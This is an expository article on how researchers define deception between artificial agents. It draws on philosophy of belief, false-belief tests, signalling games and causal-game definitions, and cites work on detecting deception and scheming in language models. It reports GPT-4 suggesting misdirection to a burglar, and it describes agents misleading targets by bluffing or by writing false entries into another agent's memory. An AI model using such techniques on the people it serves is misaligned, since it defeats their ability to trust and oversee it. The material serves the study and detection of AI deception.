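# Deception between artificial agents: inducing false beliefs, and deceivers of higher order

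## Agents, beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

Computer scientists, game theorists and philosophers all study deception between artificial agents, in which one software system brings another, roughly speaking on purpose, to believe something false. *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea back at least to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which one player tries to lead an interrogator to a wrong identification. When two people argue over whether one deceived the other, they assume that both of them have beliefs. We can't assume this of software, so we first need to say what an agent is and what it would mean for an agent to believe something.

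### What counts as an agent

An agent takes in information and chooses actions that serve some goal. In the simplest case, a programmer specifies all of its behavior. Sarkadi and colleagues designed two such agents, Donald the deceiver and Ivan the interrogator. Each has beliefs and desires, can ask and answer questions, and follows fixed rules about what to conclude from an answer.

Often, though, an agent's rules come from training instead, which adjusts the system until its choices score well. The result is a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it can observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as a set of probabilities π(D | Pa), where D is the decision and Pa is everything the agent observes when it decides. The usual way to make a goal precise is with a utility function U, which assigns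 a number to each outcome. In a game, that number is the player's payoff. An optimal policy maximizes the expected value of U.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a mapping that supplies a policy for every way the environment might shift. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind" whatever the weather. A system with a single fixed policy would keep reporting no wind, but a capable agent that learns of the fault switches to a policy that estimates the wind from the remaining measurements or from how windy the place usually is.

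A large language model alone turns text into text. Programmers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a larger program with a memory, goals and ways to act. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes an early example, the inhabitants of the simulated town of Smallville. Each inhabitant starts from a written backstory. Its program records observations as English sentences in a memory file, then uses the model to select the memories that matter and plan the day. One inhabitant, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident of the town, invited them all, and asked what they would like to do at the party.

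Deception also requires a difference in what two agents know. Friedl and colleagues divide the variables in a situation into those that an agent observes and those that are latent for it, a division that varies between agents. Neptune was latent for astronomers, who could only infer it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. Private information is what one agent observes and another does not. Agents can know different things even when they receive the same data. A drone and its operator may receive the same laser scans, which the drone can turn into shapes and distances but the operator cannot read.

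Private information can concern the agents themselves. Ivan, for example, can be credulous or sceptical. The credulous version mostly accepts an answer even when its trust in Donald is as low as 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the sceptical version requires at least 0.75. If Donald cannot observe which version it faces, it has to infer this from Ivan's behaviour. Game theorists call such hidden characteristics a player's type. An agent's preferences are also part of its type when other agents do not know them for certain.

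### What it means to credit an agent with a belief

Researchers ascribe beliefs to artificial agents on several grounds, and the grounds need not agree.

A belief may be a stored proposition. For agents like Ivan, B_Ivan(ψ) means that Ivan believes the statement ψ, and a programmer can look the belief up. The memory file of a Smallville inhabitant works in much the same way. Philosophers call the general view representationalism, which holds that to believe something is to have an inner state that carries that content and helps cause what the believer does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it hard to deny that sentences in a memory file fit this description.

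A belief may instead be a probability. Friedl and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its surroundings, from which the agent computes how likely each possibility is, given its observations. If it gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2, its honest answer to a question about the weather is "sunshine", the most likely value. Under this convention, a probabilistic agent can be simply wrong, but a tiny change in belief can be enough to make it so. A target that moves from even odds between two rooms to 51% for the wrong one now has a false best guess, though few people would call it fooled. Any probabilistic account of deception therefore has to specify how far a belief must move before the target counts as deceived.

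An agent can form a false belief without anyone having deceived it, even when the message it receives is true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with two football referees. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he makes a wrong call on a day when they are mistaken. The second has linesmen who never make a mistake, but he believes someone has bribed them, so he rejects a true report and makes a false call. Both referees honestly state their best guess. The first is wrong because he had poor information, and the second because he had a poor model of where his information came from.

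On a third view, an agent's beliefs consist in how it is disposed to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a 1984 formula from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which says roughly that an agent believes P if it tends to do what would get it the things it wants in a world where P and the rest of its beliefs are true. Daniel Dennett held that any system is a believer if we predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. These tests don't require examining the agent's internals, but they do require knowing what it wants, since searching room A is a sign of believing that the prize is there only if the agent is after the prize. Some versions of the view might also count thermometers as believers. Dennett excludes them by requiring that talk of beliefs explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

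Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that language agents have beliefs according to most theories of belief. The exceptions are theories that tie belief to conscious experience or to the particular organisation of human cognition. A more practical worry is that a language model's beliefs may be unstable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts a broadly functional view of belief, on which a model's beliefs still depend on context far more than a person's or an animal's do. An experimenter who changes the description of a situation may change what the model believes or may only prompt it to play a part, and the two are difficult to tell apart. Without establishing what the model believed, the experimenter cannot say whether a false statement was a lie.

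### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend. The phrase comes from a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. Primatologists concluded that they don't and stopped pursuing the question for a time, according to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, but psychologists began to ask it about children.

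Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the classic false-belief test in 1983. A boy, Maxi, puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and leaves. While he is out, somebody moves it to the green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back, and the right answer is the blue cupboard. According to the abstract reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, no child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. A later version with two dolls, Sally and Anne, and a marble works similarly.

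Maxi's belief in the story has to be false. If the chocolate were still where he had left it, a child could predict where he would search from its location alone, without considering what he believed, a point that Bloom and German (2000) take from Dennett and others. The child's answer shows whether the child is using Maxi's belief or the chocolate's location only when Maxi believes the chocolate is in one cupboard and it is actually in another.

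Wimmer and Perner then asked children where Maxi would tell a rival to look if he wanted to keep the chocolate from him. Maxi thinks it is in the blue cupboard, so he will send the rival to the green one, where it really is. Children who had passed the first question also got this right 85% of the time. The case is awkward for definitions of deception because Maxi says what he believes to be false and intends to mislead, but what he says is true and leads his rival to the chocolate.

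Deceiving on purpose seems to require theory of mind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives Wimmer and Perner's reason, that the deceiver must make the other's false belief a sub-goal of its own plan. It is riskier to infer from a successful trick that the deceiver understands beliefs. *Small-scale deceit* (1989) reported on 50 children aged two and a half to five playing a hide-and-seek board game, and offered their spontaneous deceptive strategies as evidence in a dispute over whether children under about four have any understanding of beliefs. A sceptic can always reply that the child has learned which moves keep a treasure hidden without understanding why they work.

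The same doubt applies to language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts a scenario in which a burglar demands to know where an expensive item is. GPT-4, a model from 2023, consistently suggested pointing to another room, while an older GPT-3 model failed at deception even in simple scenarios. That result could be due to the number of burglar stories in the training data. The models' internal activations provide better evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers gave false-belief stories to two fairly small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on their activations. The probes could separately identify what the character believed and what was actually the case. When the researchers pushed the activations along the directions the probes had found, the models' performance on theory-of-mind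 tasks changed, even on tasks for which they had not trained the probes. So the models do represent the two perspectives separately, and the difference affects their answers. Frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but the same work describes their performance as brittle.

### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is about the world, such as Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. A second-order belief is about someone's first-order belief, as when Maxi's sister believes that Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard. A third-order belief is about a second-order belief, as when Maxi believes that his sister believes that he believes that it is there. Sarkadi and colleagues write higher-order beliefs by nesting the belief operator, so B_Donald(B_Ivan(ψ)) means that Donald believes that Ivan believes ψ.

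The numbering can be confusing, because an agent with first-order theory of mind has second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about other agents' first-order beliefs. A child who passes Maxi's test is an example of such an agent.

Long sentences of this kind can also make a problem look deeper than it is. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched someone move the cake, and all knew that the others were watching, that one event settles the answer and a respondent can ignore the nesting. The paper therefore counts how many distinct events it takes to determine the beliefs at successive layers. Of the 120 fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an established test set, only 2.5% needed four events. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shallower question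 or the object's actual location.

On new questions that did need a separate event for each layer, four leading models averaged 73.5% at the first order, 44.6% at the second and 20.0% at the fourth. GPT-6 Sol, the best of them, fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. Volunteers who could not reread the stories did no better, scoring about 9% on the fourth and fifth orders combined. Much of the difficulty seems to be in keeping track of who knows what. You et al. also had each model convert a story once into records of who saw what and who knew about it, then used an ordinary program to look up the answers. With that help, GPT-6 Sol scored 76% at the fourth order and 90% at the fifth on the written stories, compared with 42% and 44% using step-by-step reasoning. A deceiver that combined a language model with such a program could presumably track others' beliefs to higher orders than the model could alone.

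In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had subjects play games instead of answering questions about stories, and inferred the depth of their reasoning from their choices. In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the payoffs reward an employee who correctly anticipates the employer. An employee might simply repeat what has worked before. They might track how often the employer inspects, which gives them a first-order belief about what the employer will do. Or they might also allow for how the employer reacts to their own past choices, which takes a second-order belief. Sohail and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to the choices of 67 people, and the second-order model fitted best. The experimenters had told these people that their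 opponent was a real person, but it was an algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors against opponents with three different depths of reasoning, GPT-5 adjusted its own depth to each opponent and outperformed the human players. A good fit shows that an agent chooses as if it had nested beliefs. On the dispositional view, that is nearly all there is to having them, while a representationalist would still want to examine the agent's internal workings.

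### The two-room game

A small game brings all of these notions together. It has two players, a deceiver and a target, and both know the rules:

1. A prize lies in room A or room B, with equal chance.
2. The deceiver knows which room it is in. The target does not.
3. The deceiver sends a message, "the prize is in A" or "the prize is in B", which may be true or false.
4. The target hears the message and searches one room.
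5. If the prize is in that room, the target takes it. Otherwise the deceiver keeps it. Whoever ends up with the prize gets a payoff of 1, and the other player gets 0.

Only the deceiver knows which room holds the prize. The deceiver's policy determines which message it sends for each location. It might always name the room with the prize, always name the empty room, or always say "A". The target's policy determines which room it searches after each message. It might search the room named, the other room, or the same room every time. Either player may also choose partly at random. The target may be a trusting or a suspicious type, and the deceiver may be unable to tell which. Before the message, the target gives each room a probability of one half of holding the prize. How the message changes that belief depends on what the target believes about the deceiver.

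A theory of deception between artificial agents has to explain what must be true for one agent to have deceived another, and what it means for one deceiver to be of higher order than another. A target that ignores the deceiver's message and guesses will end up in the empty room half the time, so the outcome alone does not settle whether the deceiver brought it about. Two deceivers can also send their targets to the empty room in different ways, one by naming that room to a target that trusts it, and the other by naming the true room to a target that expects a lie. Naming the true room looks like the deeper trick, but it is not obvious what makes it deeper.

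## What the standard definition requires, condition by condition

Most philosophers who write about deception start from some version of the same definition. In Thomas Carson's 2010 version, x deceives y exactly when x intentionally brings y to believe a statement p that is false and that x does not believe. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon argues that a simpler dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad, because it implies that a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever looks at it.

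Carson's wording contains four conditions: the belief is false, the deceiver does not share it, the deceiver caused it, and the deceiver meant to cause it. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) describes a simple case that meets all four. Bill knows that his bike is in poor condition but tells Anne that it is in perfect shape. She believes him and buys the bike for a hundred dollars, and on her first ride the brakes don't work.

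### The four conditions

"Deceive" is a success verb, so Bill has not deceived Anne until she holds a false belief. Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall* contains a case that fails this condition. Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, and Gris happens to be there. Although Ibbieta meant to mislead them, the guards ended up with a true belief, much as Maxi's rival would at the green cupboard.

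Some authors would still count Ibbieta as a deceiver, because they judge the error from the deceiver's point of view. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, holds that someone who thinks the earth is round and convinces another person that it is flat has intentionally deceived them, even if the earth turns out to be flat. Sarkadi and colleagues use a similar test for their two programs, in which Donald succeeds when Ivan reaches a conclusion that Donald believes is false and wants Ivan to reach. A program can apply that test using only its own beliefs and its model of the target, whereas Carson's test requires someone who knows the facts. The two tests give different results only when the deceiver is mistaken, which can't happen in the two-room game because the deceiver knows which room holds the prize.

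The requirement that the deceiver not share the belief rules out honest mistakes. If Steffi wrongly thinks that there is no philosophy talk on Friday and tells Paul so, she doesn't deceive him, even though he believes her. Older, stricter versions of the definition required the deceiver to believe that p is false. Carson's version also covers people like Michael, who has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it isn't. The difference could matter for language models, which may assert things they have no settled belief about. Under Carson's definition, but not the older ones, a model could deceive someone about such things if it also met the other conditions.

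The third condition is that the deceiver causes the false belief. Suppose the target in the two-room game has already concluded, for its own reasons, that the prize is in room B, and ignores the deceiver when it says "B". If the prize is in room A, the target's belief is false, but the deceiver did not cause it.

Philosophers disagree about which ways of causing a false belief count as deception. If Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, Mahon denies that Andrew has deceived him. Under Mahon's definition, the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the target bases the belief. Andrew deceives Ben if he writes a book that purports to prove vampires exist and it convinces Ben, but not if he merely gets Ben to read someone else's. Carson is willing to accept causes of any kind. Mahon later reviewed Carson's *Lying and Deception*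 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews and conceded that the brain operation should "at least be up for consideration" as deception.

This is a practical question for artificial agents. The agents in Smallville keep their memories as sentences in a file, and another agent with access to that file could write "the prize is in room B" into it. That is deception on the broad reading, but on Mahon's it is tampering, because the target never drew a conclusion from evidence. An agent that fed the target false sensor data would deceive it on either reading.

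The remaining condition is intention. Steffi tells Paul, this time correctly, that there is a talk on Friday about "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. She causes a false belief that she does not share, but she does not intend to. Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs, whether intentionally or not.

A harder case is a false belief that the speaker foresees but does not want. Carson imagines a witness to a murder who testifies that he did not see the defendant do it, because he fears the defendant will otherwise kill him. His survival depends on giving this testimony but not on anyone believing it, so for Carson any deception is an unintended side effect. One way to separate such cases from Bill's is to ask what the speaker would do if the listener were certain to disbelieve him. The witness would testify the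 same way, while Bill would have no reason to praise the bike. Intention is the hardest of the four conditions to apply to software, and Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, would replace it even for people with a condition on the behaviour's function.

### Why the definition turns on false belief

Mandava and Millum divide ways of influencing a choice into changing a person's options and changing how the person perceives them. A robber who says "your money or your life" changes the options by making refusal worse, and Mudit, who offers Frank twenty dollars to wash his car, changes them by making agreement better. Both methods can work on someone who understands the situation perfectly. Bill used the second kind of influence, because he changed what Anne thought she was buying and left the bike and its price the same.

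Persuasion also works through beliefs, as when a runner reminds a friend that his marathon is only a month away, but the beliefs are true. Some manipulation works without false beliefs. A Hare Krishna member hands a passer-by a flower and then asks for a donation, which plays on her urge to return a gift. She may know exactly what he is doing and still donate. A deceiver, by contrast, can leave the target's wants and reasoning alone, and the target picks the option that would be best if its beliefs were true. According to Carson, deception usually harms people because they cannot pursue their ends effectively when they act on false beliefs.

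Threats and deception can overlap. If the robber's gun is not loaded and he has no other weapon, he has not changed his victim's options, since keeping the money is as safe as it was before he appeared. He gets the money because the victim falsely believes that refusing is dangerous.

The two-room game shows the contrast. Suppose the prize is in room A and the target knows it. Searching A is worth 1 to the target and searching B is worth 0. To get the target to search B, the other player could pay it more than 1, threaten a penalty of more than 1 for searching A, or lock room A. In all three cases the target still knows where the prize is. A deceiver leaves both rooms open and the prize in place, and changes only the probabilities the target acts on. *Information-theoretic models of deception* (Kopp, Korb and Mills, 2018) takes the same idea from a decision-theoretic model by Greenberg. In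 that model, a rational player chooses the action with the highest expected payoff according to its own probabilities, and deception works by shifting those probabilities.

Let q be the probability that the target gives to the prize being in room B. It expects a payoff of q from searching B and 1 − q from searching A, so it searches B whenever q is above one half. The deceiver's expected payoff is the chance that the target searches the empty room. With the prize in A, there are three cases:

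| What the target believes | Value of q | What it does | Deceiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prize is in A (true) | near 0 | searches A | 0 |
| Either room is equally likely | 1/2 | guesses | 1/2 |
| The prize is in B (false) | near 1 | searches B | 1 |

An ignorant target finds the prize half the time, while a trusting target that is falsely told "the prize is in B" never finds it. The false belief raises the deceiver's expected payoff from 1/2 to 1. Telling a trusting target the truth lowers the payoff to 0. Saying nothing leaves q at 1/2 and the payoff unchanged. The rules require the deceiver to send a message, but always saying "A" to a target that knows the deceiver does this has the same effect as silence.

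The deceiver's gain does not depend on how convinced the target is. The target searches room B whether q is 0.51 or 0.99, so the gain is a poor measure of how badly the deceiver fooled it.

### Deceiving without lying, and lying without deceiving

On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement that one believes to be false, to another person, with the intention that this person believe it to be true. Deceiving someone does not require addressing them or making a statement, and any statement made can be one the deceiver believes. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the target come to hold a false belief.

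True statements can deceive. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with Valentino last night. If John concludes that she has not seen Valentino this week, Mary has deceived him without saying anything false. Philosophers call a misleading truth of this kind a palter. In a double bluff, a true statement deceives because the target expects a lie.

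Actions can also induce false beliefs. Immanuel Kant's example is someone who packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. In the two-room game, a deceiver could stand guard outside the empty room. The target also doesn't have to be the person the deceiver is talking to. Simpson describes Alice telling Bruce, who is in on the plan, that there are no police on the road, so that Clive will overhear. Alice hasn't lied to Bruce, because she isn't trying to fool him. In Simpson's view she hasn't lied to Clive either, because she never openly asked for his trust, but she has deceived him if he believes what he hears.

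Lies that don't deceive are just as common. Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today. Nicole doesn't believe her, but Sophie has still lied. Ibbieta lied to the guards but gave them accurate information. Simpson distinguishes degrees of success, using the example of a speaker who falsely says that it is raining. The lie succeeds fully if the hearer comes to believe that it is raining, and partly if the hearer thinks that the speaker is sincere but mistaken. If the hearer sees that the speaker wants to seem sincere and isn't taken in, the speaker has lied but achieved nothing.

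The partial success still leaves the hearer with a false belief, though about the speaker's beliefs rather than the weather. Sometimes that is all the speaker wants. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly takes for an informant, that there are no informants in his organisation. The boss wants the henchman to believe that the boss believes this, but doesn't expect the henchman to believe it himself. If the plan works, the boss has deceived him.

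Testing artificial agents for lies therefore requires different evidence from testing them for deception. A test for lies compares what an agent asserts with what it believes. It would flag Sophie, although nobody believed her, and pass Mary, who said only true things. A test for deception has to establish what the target believed afterwards and what it would have believed otherwise.

### Ignorance, and errors the target already had

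Carson's short definition refers to causing a belief, which suggests a new one. In 1977, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued for a much wider view, in which a deceiver may give the target a false belief, maintain a false belief it already has, make it lose a true belief, or stop it from gaining a true belief. The deceiver can do each of these by acting or by allowing something to happen, which makes eight kinds of deception.

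The least controversial addition is keeping a false belief in place. One of Carson's versions of the definition adds "or persist in believing", and Mahon's own definition includes this too. The act counts only if, without it, the target would have given up the false belief or been more likely to. Suppose the target in the two-room game wrongly believes that the prize is in B and is about to see it through a window of room A. Drawing the curtain raises the deceiver's expected payoff from 0 to 1. That is twice what the deceiver gains by lying to an ignorant target, so it would be strange for a definition to count only the lie as deception.

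Kopp and colleagues include this case, since they define deception as an action or intentional inaction that aims to bring about or maintain a false belief. Sarkadi and colleagues exclude it from their model by assuming that Ivan does not yet hold the belief Donald wants it to reach. They reason that Donald cannot cause a belief Ivan already has. They also note that dropping this assumption would complicate Ivan's reasoning, so the restriction partly reflects what was practical to build.

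Philosophers disagree most about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deception. According to Chisholm and Feehan, someone who hides a page of the newspaper so that another person won't learn of a distant earthquake has deceived that person. Mahon replies that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. Mahon's *Secrets vs. Lies* also distinguishes two ways of leaving someone ignorant. A speaker is reticent if she leaves out information she considers irrelevant to the exchange, and keeps a secret if she considers it relevant. A passenger who doesn't tell the stranger in the next seat about her tumour is reticent. If she doesn't tell her children, she may well be keeping a secret. Neither is deception as long as she doesn't intend anyone to believe something false.

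Don Fallis likewise reserves the word "deception" for cases involving false beliefs, but says that leaving people ignorant is arguably no better morally, since it manipulates what they know and thereby what they do. Mahon objects that, on this view, the passenger's silence towards a stranger is morally no different from her silence towards her own children.

The two-room game partly supports Fallis. If the target is about to learn that the prize is in A, preventing this raises the deceiver's payoff from 0 to 1/2. Lying to an ignorant target raises it from 1/2 to 1. The two gains are equal, so the payoffs give no reason to treat ignorance and error differently.

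The distinction between ignorance and false belief matters once the target can investigate. If looking into a room before choosing reduces the target's payoff by 0.1, a target that looks is sure to get the prize, for a net payoff of 0.9. An ignorant target expects only 0.5 from a guess, so it looks, and the deceiver gets nothing. A target that is 95% sure the prize is in room B expects 0.95 from searching there, so it goes to the empty room without looking first. An agent that knows it is ignorant has a reason to ask questions, as Ivan does when it questions Donald, but an agent with a confident false belief doesn't. This seems a good reason to keep a separate word for causing error, whatever the moral comparison turns out to be.

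Kopp and colleagues' definition of deception refers to false beliefs, but they also classify as deception two techniques that produce only uncertainty, flooding a target with noise and disabling its means of gathering information. In both cases the target can tell that something is wrong. For example, a card player might sit in front of a bright window so that his opponent cannot read his face. Under Carson's definition this does not deceive the opponent, who only lacks information.

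Silence can also produce a false belief if the target expects to hear something. Carson's example is a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that her client could claim and doesn't mention it. He counts this as deception because the client was entitled to expect the information and now believes that there is no way to save more. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Mahon objects that the client's clear expectation doesn't prove that the adviser intended to deceive. This doesn't dispute the effect on the client's beliefs. If the client initially thinks an exemption is as likely as not, and trusts the adviser to mention one 95% of the time if it exists, then after she says nothing the client should put the chance of an exemption at 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. Her silence shifts the client's belief about as far as a false statement would. The silent deceiver in the two-room game gains nothing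 only because its target doesn't expect to hear anything.

### Whether the deceiver has to gain

Carson's definition does not require the deceiver to benefit. People who study artificial agents often add such a condition, though they don't all add the same one. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021), a review of learning agents that can reward one another, uses the definition from *The evolution of deception* (Bond and Robinson, 1988): "false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". This definition does not require intention, and the word "tends" allows for the occasional lie that backfires.

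Sarkadi and colleagues instead require that the deceiver act "with the aim of achieving an ulterior goal or desire". The deceiver may fail to achieve this goal, and the goal need not be selfish. Kopp and colleagues don't require any gain for the deceiver. They mention only the target's loss, which they say the deceiver may or may not intend.

Whether a white lie counts as deception depends on how the definition is worded. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, gives the example of a student who asks whether their essay is the worst in the class, and a teacher who says it isn't when it is. Erat and Gneezy (2011), in *White Lies*, distinguish Pareto white lies, which help both the liar and the other person, from altruistic white lies, which help the other person at the liar's expense. Many of their participants were reluctant to tell even a lie that helped everyone, but a fair number were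 willing to tell one that cost them something.

If the student believes the teacher, the lie is deception under Carson's definition and under Kopp and colleagues'. It is also deception under Sarkadi and colleagues' definition if sparing someone's feelings can be an ulterior goal. Under Bond and Robinson's, the answer depends on whether the teacher benefits. A teacher who lies to avoid an awkward conversation benefits, and so deceives. A teacher who lies out of kindness, and will have to spend an hour helping to rewrite the essay, may not benefit, in which case the lie is not deception. That is hard to accept, because both teachers intentionally give the student the same false belief.

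A defender of the benefit condition could reply that the kind teacher does benefit, because the teacher wanted the student to be happy. But if benefit only means getting more of what one wants, the condition excludes no deliberate deception by an agent with an optimal policy, since such an agent by definition always does what best serves its utility function. A narrower reading, on which benefit means money, prizes or offspring, excludes white lies. Sarkadi and colleagues' wording falls between these two readings. Read strictly, it excludes only an agent that wants the target to be wrong for no further reason, and it isn't clear why that agent shouldn't count as a deceiver.

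Gain and deception can also occur without each other. Krstić's example is the familiar message saying that a distant uncle in Nigeria has left the recipient a fortune, payable once the recipient has wired a fee. A recipient who sees through the story might send the money out of pity, so the swindler profits without deceiving anyone. Another might believe the story but have no money to send, so the swindler deceives them and gains nothing. Krstić concludes that the gain explains why the deceiver deceives, while misleading the target is what makes it deception.

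That seems the right place for advantage, because it predicts how often agents will deceive and whom they will pick. In the two-room game, a lie to an ignorant target is worth telling only if it costs the deceiver less than 1/2. When Kopp and colleagues simulated populations of agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on the cost of deceiving. But advantage is a bad guide to whether agents have deceived. Chelărescu describes a game called Harvest, in which agents gather apples that grow back only if enough are left. An agent with unlimited rewards could pay the others to explore less and keep most of the apples for itself. Chelărescu calls this deception, and the agent clearly gains from it. But paying agents to stay away changes their payoffs, which makes it an offer in Mandava and Millum's terms. It becomes deception if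 the others also come to believe, wrongly, that staying away is in their own long-term interest.

The benefit condition comes largely from biology. Fireflies mislead other fireflies without intending to, as far as anyone knows, so a definition that requires intention excludes them. According to Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, several researchers therefore require only that the sender benefit from sending a misleading signal. A signal that benefits its sender will recur, so this condition distinguishes deception from accident, as intention does in Carson's definition. Some biologists also require harm to the receiver. Birch attributes this to their reluctance to say that an animal's signal has false content, which leads them to describe its effect on the receiver instead. A definition that already requires a false belief and an intention to cause it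 needs neither the benefit condition nor the harm condition.

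## Definitions that rest on behaviour and its effects

To apply Carson's definition, we have to know what the deceiver believes and intends. With animals and people, we can usually infer one from the other. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which any two often let an observer predict the third. We know that a dog wants to eat, play and avoid harm, so we can infer much of what it believes from its actions. Researchers disagree about what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer has only its actions, and many pairings of belief and desire fit the same transcript. In conversation, the model's only actions are statements, so an observer can check them only against each other and can't catch the model acting against its words, as we can with a human liar.

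Some researchers want a functional definition of deception, one that refers to behaviour and its effects and makes no claims about inner mental states. Some of them keep belief and intention but define both by what an agent does and would do in other circumstances. Others drop intention and ask whether an agent's signals regularly produce false beliefs that serve its ends. Not all research on deception defines it formally. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

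### A game drawn as a causal graph

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep belief and intention in their definition of deception. They use structural causal games, which are diagrams of games with probabilities attached. Chance variables stand for facts about the environment, decision variables for the agents' choices, and utility variables for their payoffs. A solid arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. A dotted arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent sees the variable before deciding. The game's designer supplies the probabilities for chance and utility variables, and the agents' policies supply those for decisions.

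The diagram is useful because an analyst can add an arrow, or hold one variable at a chosen value, and work out what the agents would then do. Ward and colleagues define belief and intention through comparisons of this kind. Their main example, adapted from the economics of signalling, is a war game with two players:

1. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. It knows which, and the target does not.
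2. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees what it does.
3. The target attacks or holds back. It gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one, and 0 otherwise.
4. The signaller gets 2 if the target does not attack it, plus 1 for taking the action its type prefers. Strong signallers prefer to defend and weak ones to retreat.

The signaller's payoffs are therefore:

| Signaller's type and action | Target attacks | Target holds back |
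|---|---|---|
| Strong, defends | 1 | 3 |
| Strong, retreats | 0 | 2 |
| Weak, retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Weak, defends | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the target attacks signallers that retreat and holds back from those that defend. A strong signaller defends and gets 3. A weak one gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so it defends as well. Since both types defend, the target learns nothing from a defence and still thinks the signaller 90% likely to be strong. Holding back earns the target 0.9 on average and attacking only 0.1, so it holds back. Neither player can gain by changing its policy alone, so this pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium.

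If weak signallers honestly retreated, the target would always choose correctly and score 1. The bluff reduces the target's average score to 0.9 and raises the signaller's from 2.8 to 2.9.

### Belief, intention and deception in the war game

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. Let φ be "the signaller is strong". To test whether the target believes φ, we add a dotted arrow that lets it see whether φ is true. It would then attack weak signallers and spare strong ones. In the actual game it never attacks, so it acts as though it knew φ was true, and it would have attacked had it known φ was false. The target therefore believes the signaller is strong, and this belief is false in one game out of ten.

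Without the second half of the definition, a target that never attacked anyone would count as believing that every signaller was strong. Philosophers call the attitude the definition describes "acceptance", to distinguish it from belief. Ward and colleagues argue that acceptance is what matters between agents that have a reason to influence each other's behaviour.

An agent intends an effect if that effect is its reason for choosing as it does. To test this, we suppose the effect is guaranteed and ask whether the agent would choose differently. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would get 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would retreat. It therefore defends to stop the target from attacking.

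The definition of deception combines these two ideas. A signaller S deceives a target T about φ if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It intends the target to hold back, and the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong (φ). The signaller does not believe φ, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak, so its behaviour does not respond to φ.

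By the same reasoning, the signaller does not believe that it is weak either, although it has seen that it is. The third condition requires only the absence of a belief, so the definition still gives the right verdict. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, sets a stricter standard by requiring a deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the facts while it misleads. The signaller has such a picture, but nothing it does in this game can show that it does. To test for one, an experimenter would have to add another decision that depends on the signaller's strength, such as whether to call for reinforcements.

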